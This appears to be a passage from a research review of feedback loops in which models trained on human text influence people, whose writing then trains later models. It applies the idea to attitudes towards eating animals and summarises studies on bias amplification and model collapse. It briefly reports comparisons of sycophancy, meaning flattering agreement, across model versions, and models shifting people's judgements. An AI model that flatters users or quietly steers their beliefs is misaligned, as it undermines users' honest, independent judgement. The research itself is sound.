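In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with traits more easily recognised as attitudes, such as cynicism about human nature or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. In one set of experiments, they trained a model to write documents with a given trait, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those documents, and repeated the process. No human text entered after the start, so s and a were both 1, and any change in the trait from one round to the next gives a rough estimate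 of g.

The trait became clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 such trials. Usually it persisted or faded, which suggests that g is seldom above 1. When a trait grew, the writing tended to become less coherent, which a developer would probably notice. In a related experiment with chat answers, a superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but nearly vanished when it had learned from 26.

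However, "clearly stronger" meant a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, so a 9% increase in a modest lean would have counted as no growth. The researchers also used small sets of examples rather than a web corpus. Liu, Xu and colleagues did find exaggeration when they trained models on a mixture of opposing survey answers, and attitudes to meat are closer to that than to a single strong trait. So g could be near 1 for a view expressed in nearly all the text on a subject, and higher for one that a modest majority holds.

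Roe and colleagues found one kind of training that reliably amplified traits. They repeatedly trained the same model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. Restarting from the original model in each round almost always prevented the amplification. A company does something similar to the first method when it repeatedly updates one model on its users' approval. If most users give a thumbs-up to recipes with meat, these updates could strengthen the model's tendency to suggest meat, even if none of the recipes reach the web.

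### Random loss and selective publication

An average can stay the same while rare ways of writing disappear. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies this with models simple enough to analyse exactly. These models generate each word from counts of which words followed the previous few in a corpus. Their output then replaces some or all of the corpus, and new models are trained on the result.

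If a word makes up a share p of the text, the chance that it is missing from M newly generated words is roughly

(1 − p)^M

A word that appears once in a corpus of 100,000 words has about a 37% chance of disappearing when the models replace the whole corpus with the same amount of text. In the simplest version of this process, a lost word can never come back, so losses accumulate even though every word's expected share stays the same in each round. Riis ran the process on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. After 12 rounds of complete replacement, 47% of the vocabulary and 21% of the three-word sequences were left. When the models replaced only a quarter of the text each round, 86% of the vocabulary and 72% of the sequences were left.

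Such a process would remove rare forms early, such as the use of "who" for a hen. But random loss is unlikely to matter much in a corpus the size of the web, because a phrase that occurs once in a billion words should still appear about a thousand times in a trillion. The danger is greater in small languages and on obscure subjects, such as Estonian writing about the welfare of farmed trout.

Publishers' choices can have a much larger effect. Riis distinguishes descriptive publication, which recycles whatever fits the existing text, from normative publication, which requires text to meet a standard such as correctness or novelty. In his models, descriptive publication gradually removes any pattern too long for them to process at once, but normative publication can preserve such patterns.

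By analogy, a recipe site that publishes whatever resembles its popular recipes would keep the usual phrases about meat and lose longer discussions of where the meat came from. A veterinary journal that checks evidence could keep a complicated argument about how hens experience pain. Riis cautions that in open-ended prose, a filter may only reinforce what people or editors already prefer.

He also proves that a later model trained to predict published text learns the distribution that remains after the filtering. If editors cut every remark about the hens from egg recipes, the next model learns to write egg recipes without them, whatever the cooks or their assistants first wrote. Publishers could therefore remove an assistant's lean from the published text, or introduce one that the assistant never had.

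Riis warns that if models always produce the most likely continuation, a small change in the corpus can abruptly switch which continuation they produce. Combined with the loop, this selection rule could keep an old default in place for a long time. Suppose an assistant always suggests chicken or mushrooms, whichever is more common in its corpus, and chicken starts out ahead. People publish its recipes unchanged, and these make up 24% of each new corpus.

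As people lose interest in chicken, the assistant keeps adding it, so chicken remains the more common ingredient overall until it appears in fewer than 34% of the recipes that people write themselves. The assistant then switches to mushrooms. People would have to put chicken in more than 66% of their own recipes to switch it back. An assistant that sampled ingredients in proportion to how often they appear would follow people's habits gradually.

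### Writers who accept the default

The share of an assistant's lean that people let into their writing varies. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) explain why in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, using a model of people who know what they want to write and decide how much effort to spend explaining it to an AI. The AI combines what they tell it with its knowledge of what people generally want. People with common preferences accept the default text. Those with less common preferences explain themselves more, and those with the most unusual preferences write without the AI, because explaining would take more effort than writing.

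People between the first two groups end up with text furthest from what they wanted. They differ enough from the average for the default to misrepresent them, but not enough to bother correcting it. A committed vegan would probably write her own post about a barbecue, and an enthusiastic meat-eater would be happy with the default. A man who eats fish but avoids pork because of how farms keep pigs might leave in a cheerful line about pork ribs because he agrees with most of the rest of the post.

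Castro and colleagues prove that if the AI is biased, the average bias in what people produce with it is never larger than the AI's bias. The two are close when telling the AI what they want takes people a lot of effort and writing without it takes even more. In the terms used here, a is at most 1 and depends on the task. A restaurant owner who needs descriptions of 40 dishes by the evening has more reason to accept the AI's defaults than someone writing to a newspaper about a planned slaughterhouse.

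The researchers then trained each new AI in their model on the texts from the previous round. They started from an AI that matched the population, so this part is about how much views vary rather than whether they lean one way. If everyone uses the AI and there is a limit to how unusual anyone's preferences are, all texts express the same position after a finite number of rounds. If people can write alone, variety never disappears completely. In the simulations, variety rose and fell because people with the most unusual preferences stopped using an AI that no longer suited them, and their unaided texts then made the next AI more useful to them.

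Adding fresh human text also helped, but how much depended heavily on who wrote it. Adding 1% of text from people with the most extreme preferences kept the variance of the output at 0.57, compared with 1 for people's own preferences. Adding 50% from people near the average kept it at only 0.05, because they mostly wrote what the AI would have produced anyway.

For text about animals, this suggests that a small collection from animal rights campaigners, pig farmers and hunters could do far more to preserve the range of views than another million ordinary recipes. However, the simulation took its extra text equally from both extremes. A developer who added only the campaigners' text would also shift the average view towards theirs. Filters that discard pages for their angry tone or clumsy prose can also narrow the range, if the people with the most unusual views wrote many of those pages.

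Castro and colleagues assume that people understand the AI perfectly and that their preferences never change. They acknowledge that the loss of variety could be worse if using an AI changed what people want. The man who avoids pork might get used to the line about ribs and stop minding it. His next post would then match the default even if he wrote it alone.

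## What has been observed when people and models influence each other repeatedly

Any calculation about the loop depends on how strongly people and models respond to each other. Several studies have measured or simulated these responses over more than one step. None concerns views on animals or meat, and most cover only part of the loop.

### From people to a model and back to people

The study that comes closest to a full loop with real participants is about whether faces look sad. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people a series of 12-face sets, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias that shrank with practice.

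The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. It called 65% of new sets "more sad", so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15. Only 63% of the participants' answers were correct, and this inconsistency seems to explain the growth. When the researchers trained the classifier on correct answers with 3% of them switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it called every set sad. Because the random answers were unrelated to the faces, the classifier did best by always giving the more common answer, like an assistant that always suggests the most common ingredient.

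Another 50 people judged faces alone and then with the classifier. On each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's answer for that trial, were "more sad" 61% of the time in the last block, compared with 50% when they had judged alone. They had learned the classifier's bias, as well as sometimes copying its answers.

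Three further groups saw answers from other people, or saw answers with a false label.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 51% | 61% | 33% |
| Classifier | Another person | 51% | 55% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49% | 55% | 32% |
| People | Another person | 51% on average | no significant rise | 11% |

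The human partners had learned from the first participants' answers, as the classifier had, but they said "more sad" only 55% of the time, so they had less bias to pass on. Participants also adopted other people's answers almost three times as often when a label led them to think an AI had produced those answers.

In one pass, a bias of 3 points among the first participants grew to 11 points among later ones. The bias would certainly keep growing if the loop continued this way. But the classifier was trained only on people's answers, always gave a definite answer, and gave 300 of them in a session to people who had little other information. Someone who reads a suggestion about pork has years of experience with food to weigh against it.

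The effect was much weaker in a second task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points, or about 5 points in a follow-up with longer exposure. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants saw these pictures three at a time for a second and a half. Afterwards they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. People who saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. By analogy, generated pictures of dinners could make meat seem more usual to people who scroll past them, though nobody has tested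 this.

In these experiments, influence passes from people to a model and back to people, or only from a model to people. Nobody trained a second classifier on the answers of the people who had learned the first one's bias. The face and dot tasks also had correct answers, which the participants were trying to find.

### Recommendations that reverse a stereotype

People can also move towards a bias opposite to their own. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people in four experiments to choose character traits that fitted their first impressions of strangers in photographs. Without advice, participants tended to choose traits that matched gender stereotypes. They then judged new faces with recommendations that they believed an AI had based on the photographs, but the researchers had prepared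 these in advance, using GPT-3.5 to write them in two of the experiments.

Recommendations that followed the stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotypical, while recommendations that went against them reversed the pattern, so that participants chose more typically male traits for women than for men. Neutral descriptions removed the stereotyping in one experiment but not in another, where GPT-3.5 had more freedom over the wording.

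Allan and colleagues conclude that advice challenging a stereotype has less influence than advice reinforcing it. Participants' choices showed between 37% and 51% of the bias in the recommendations when the advice reinforced a stereotype, and between 21% and 45% when it challenged one. The difference was statistically significant in the first two experiments but not in the two that used GPT-3.5.

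However, this measure includes the stereotyping that people started with. Suppose their choices begin with a bias of 10, the advice has a bias of either 100 or −100, and people always move 40% of the way towards it. Reinforcing advice would take them to 46 and challenging advice to −34, even though they responded equally to both. This could explain some or all of the reported difference. The experiments therefore give only weak support to the idea that an assistant biased towards convention, such as one that takes meat for granted, has an advantage over one biased against convention.

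The recommendations stayed on the screen while participants chose, so the results show immediate influence but may not show a change in belief. The results also cover only the model's influence on people.

### Counting the same belief twice

A feedback loop between people and models can make people surer of a view they already hold. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that fish hardly feel pain, and its developer trains the next version on conversations like hers. She then reads the same claim in the new version's answer and takes it as independent confirmation, although it comes partly from what she said.

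Qiu and colleagues build their mathematical model around this mistake. One AI and N − 1 people are trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every person makes a new measurement with random error and combines it with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines the estimates of all the people. Both the AI and the people give more weight to estimates stated with more certainty, but discount that certainty according to how much they trust the source. The AI's trust in each person is λ1, and each person's trust in the AI is λ2. A trust of 1 means accepting the stated certainty in full, and a trust of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

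If each person starts with one unit of certainty, the AI receives (N − 1) × λ1 units from them. Each person then gets back λ2 times that amount. The certainty that returns equals the certainty that went in when

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 = 1

Below this threshold, the echo shrinks on every trip, so new measurements eventually outweigh it and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. Above it, the echo grows faster than new evidence accumulates, so early measurements permanently fix the group's estimate. With 100 people and a trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product of the number of people and the two levels of trust is exactly 1. If both levels of trust rise to 0.2, the product is 4, and every trip quadruples the inherited certainty.

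The error in what Qiu and colleagues call a false belief above the threshold may be small, because the estimate is a weighted average of many early measurements. If 100 people make independent errors, the average will typically be wrong by around a tenth of a single person's error or less. The damage is greater if the early measurements share a mistake, because later evidence cannot correct it.

The threshold also depends on the AI adding up people's certainty. If it averaged instead, λ1 would be 1 / (N − 1), and the product would pass 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Training on text is probably closer to averaging, since a thousand posts that split 60 to 40 teach a model roughly the same balance as a hundred posts with the same split. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to reduce their trust as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee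 lock-in.

A model might avoid some of the problem if it could recognise when people are repeating its earlier output. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested this in a simulation where an AI issued reports and simulated people repeated them without adding evidence. Training models to be less sensitive to these inherited reports reduced the resulting drift and related errors by 65% to 91% on average. Doing the same with a web corpus would require knowing which posts repeat a model's earlier output, and posts rarely include that information.

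### Whether the threshold applies to a moral attitude

People who argue about eating animals disagree partly about facts, such as whether trout feel pain and whether a growing child needs meat. Studies can supply new measurements on these questions, and the model by Qiu and colleagues suits them reasonably well. A mistaken belief about children's diets could become harder to correct if parents kept hearing it from a chatbot that had learned it from other parents.

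People who disagree about how much a trout's pain matters may not be making noisy measurements of one true value, and they have no agreed way to check who is closer. Without a true value, the model doesn't explain where people's attitudes should settle when trust is low. They might stay between people's own starting views and the AI's, as in the network model that Tsirtsis and colleagues used. Someone who thinks there is a moral truth could keep the equations, but would also have to treat people's intuitions as independent evidence of it, even though intuitions about eating animals come largely from a shared upbringing.

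Unearned certainty can grow even when there is no true value to estimate. A person who keeps hearing their own attitude from an adviser that seems independent could become harder to persuade, even if the attitude itself doesn't change. A survey that measures only whether people find eating meat acceptable would miss this.

### Simulations with artificial people

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop in ordinary language. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people revised their opinions after consulting an authority, played by the same model, which had read all 100 opinions.

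On all four topics, opinions became less varied and ended up near one end of the scale. Opinions about the legacy of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the start and about 0.9 at the end. The mathematical model does not predict this shift, since averaging balanced opinions should leave them near the middle. Something about how GPT-4.1-Nano summarises or revises opinions must have caused it.

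*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof that if idealised learners each learn from the previous one's output, what they learn ends up matching the assumptions they started with. Similarly, when people each learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers, their answers formed a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relationship the chain started with. If models are repeatedly trained on text they helped write, with little new human text, attitudes to animals might likewise move towards whatever the models favour by default, instead of people's initial attitudes growing stronger.

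The authority in this simulation received the opinions in its prompt, without any training. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained their models in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, but they also used simulated people. In each round, an image generator made 10,000 pictures, and a simulated user selected 5,000 of them according to a preference, such as one for aeroplanes. The generator was trained on the selected pictures, and the user's preference moved 1% of the way towards the generator's average output.

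When the user preferred aeroplanes and the generator trained only on selected pictures, the share showing aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the user started with a preference for cats, the pictures ended up showing cats instead. When original photographs made up 90% of each training set, all ten categories kept roughly equal shares, whichever preference the user had. When they made up half, four of the categories that the user who preferred aeroplanes did not favour fell to between 6% and 8%.

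The collapse would probably have been much the same if the user's taste had never changed, because a preference that moves 1% of the way each round can cover at most 18% of the distance in 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough original data guarantees a single stable outcome, but with a user this selective, the proof applies only if fewer than about one in ten billion pictures come from the generator. It therefore does not cover the stability they observed in experiments with 10% generated pictures.

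### Whether the WildChat logs show a loop

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They counted messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random were usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

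Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people learn to use the models for more things.

They then looked at three dates when the website replaced a model with a newer version. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards each time. Results on the other measures were mostly similar for two of the replacements, but mixed for the last GPT-3.5 version. In a further analysis of the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, although only two of these results were statistically significant.

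A downturn after an update is evidence of a feedback loop only if the new version learned from people influenced by the previous one. Qiu and colleagues assume that developers trained each version on newer user data, but they do not show what that data was. A new version can also differ in its abilities, refusals or answer length, any of which might immediately change what people ask about. New users might come for different purposes. Following the same individuals guards against a change of users, but the evidence was weaker in that analysis.

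The researchers are not certain why diversity fell. They propose randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. These would test the chatbot's influence on people but not the effect of retraining. A company could test that effect by comparing an update that used recent conversations with one that left them out. If the loop causes the falls in diversity, they should be larger after the update that used recent conversations.

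Even a confirmed fall in diversity would be little evidence of which way people's opinions had moved. Users might ask a chatbot about a narrower range of moral questions while their views on farming stayed the same, or they might stop mentioning farming altogether.

### The claim that biases compound

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* claims that biases "compound across generations", which is more than any of this evidence shows. It cites evidence that a model influences people's decisions, but none that those decisions return to training data. It also cites studies in which later models were more biased than earlier ones.

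Part of the argument is that post-training teaches models to give unbiased answers to direct questions while hidden associations keep growing. This would apply well to animals, since a model's defaults and wording about them are also harder to change through post-training than its explicit judgments.

Comparisons between successive models do not show bias growing steadily, though. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) measured gender stereotypes in pictures of occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. The average bias score rose from 28.9 to 31.5 and then 32.5, before falling to 29.1. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) found no consistent trend across five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and some biases increased again in the later ones. It measured associations in people the models invented, such as links between gender and occupation, so its results are also evidence against steady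 growth in hidden biases.

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compared four pairs of successive major versions of models on undesirable traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The newer version scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons, but because these came from only four pairs, they are weaker evidence than 30 independent tests would be. Smaller updates showed no pattern. Results on animals are also mixed. Successive Gemini models condemned fewer speciesist statements, while Claude moved from last place to first in one ranking of reasoning about animal welfare.

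These comparisons cannot show whether a loop exists. Developers change a model's size, data and post-training at once, so a bias could grow without any feedback. It could also shrink despite a loop if developers corrected it faster than the loop restored it.

Experiments that control the training data are more informative, but their results differ. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), researchers trained models repeatedly on model-written text and measured how differently they identified the occupations of men and women from biographies. This gap rose from about 10 to between 14 and 20, but stayed at roughly 11 to 13 in models trained on human text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), small models were trained on political tweets written by earlier models, and the share of neutral tweets increased. Roe and colleagues also mostly found that traits persisted or faded.

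Perhaps habitual associations grow more easily than strong opinions. If so, repeated training could strengthen the link between pigs and pork while weakening arguments for and against eating pigs. This is a guess from experiments on other subjects, and no people took part in the training loops in those experiments.

### The loop that nobody has observed

No published study appears to have retrained a model on text that people wrote with an earlier version of it, then tested the new version's influence on people's opinions, whether about animals or anything else.

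| Study | A model learns from people | A model influences people | A new model learns from the people influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allan and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | Simulated people, no training | Simulated people | Simulated people, no training |
| Qiu and colleagues, WildChat | Assumed | Possibly | Assumed |
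| Wei and colleagues | Simulated people | Simulated people | Yes, but from simulated choices |

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) studies real people working in sequence with AI. A person plans, writes, reviews or revises a text, and AI does the other three jobs. The study is meant to find out how people and AI should divide the work, which is a separate question from what a later model would learn from the finished text.

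A small version of the missing experiment would be affordable. Jakesch and colleagues collected about 500 posts about social media from each of their three groups. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the posts written with the favourable assistant and another on the posts written without an assistant, then ask new people to write with each copy. If the copies reproduced the opinions in their training posts exactly, their output would differ by 0.29 on the scale from −1 to 1. If a third of that difference carried over to the new people's posts, those posts would differ by about 0.1, and detecting that would take roughly 530 people per group.

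Researchers could do the same for meat after collecting a first set of posts about it. Training only on assisted posts would make the feedback much stronger than in a web corpus, where other text dilutes such posts. If the second group of writers showed no shift even then, amplification through co-written web text would look considerably less likely.
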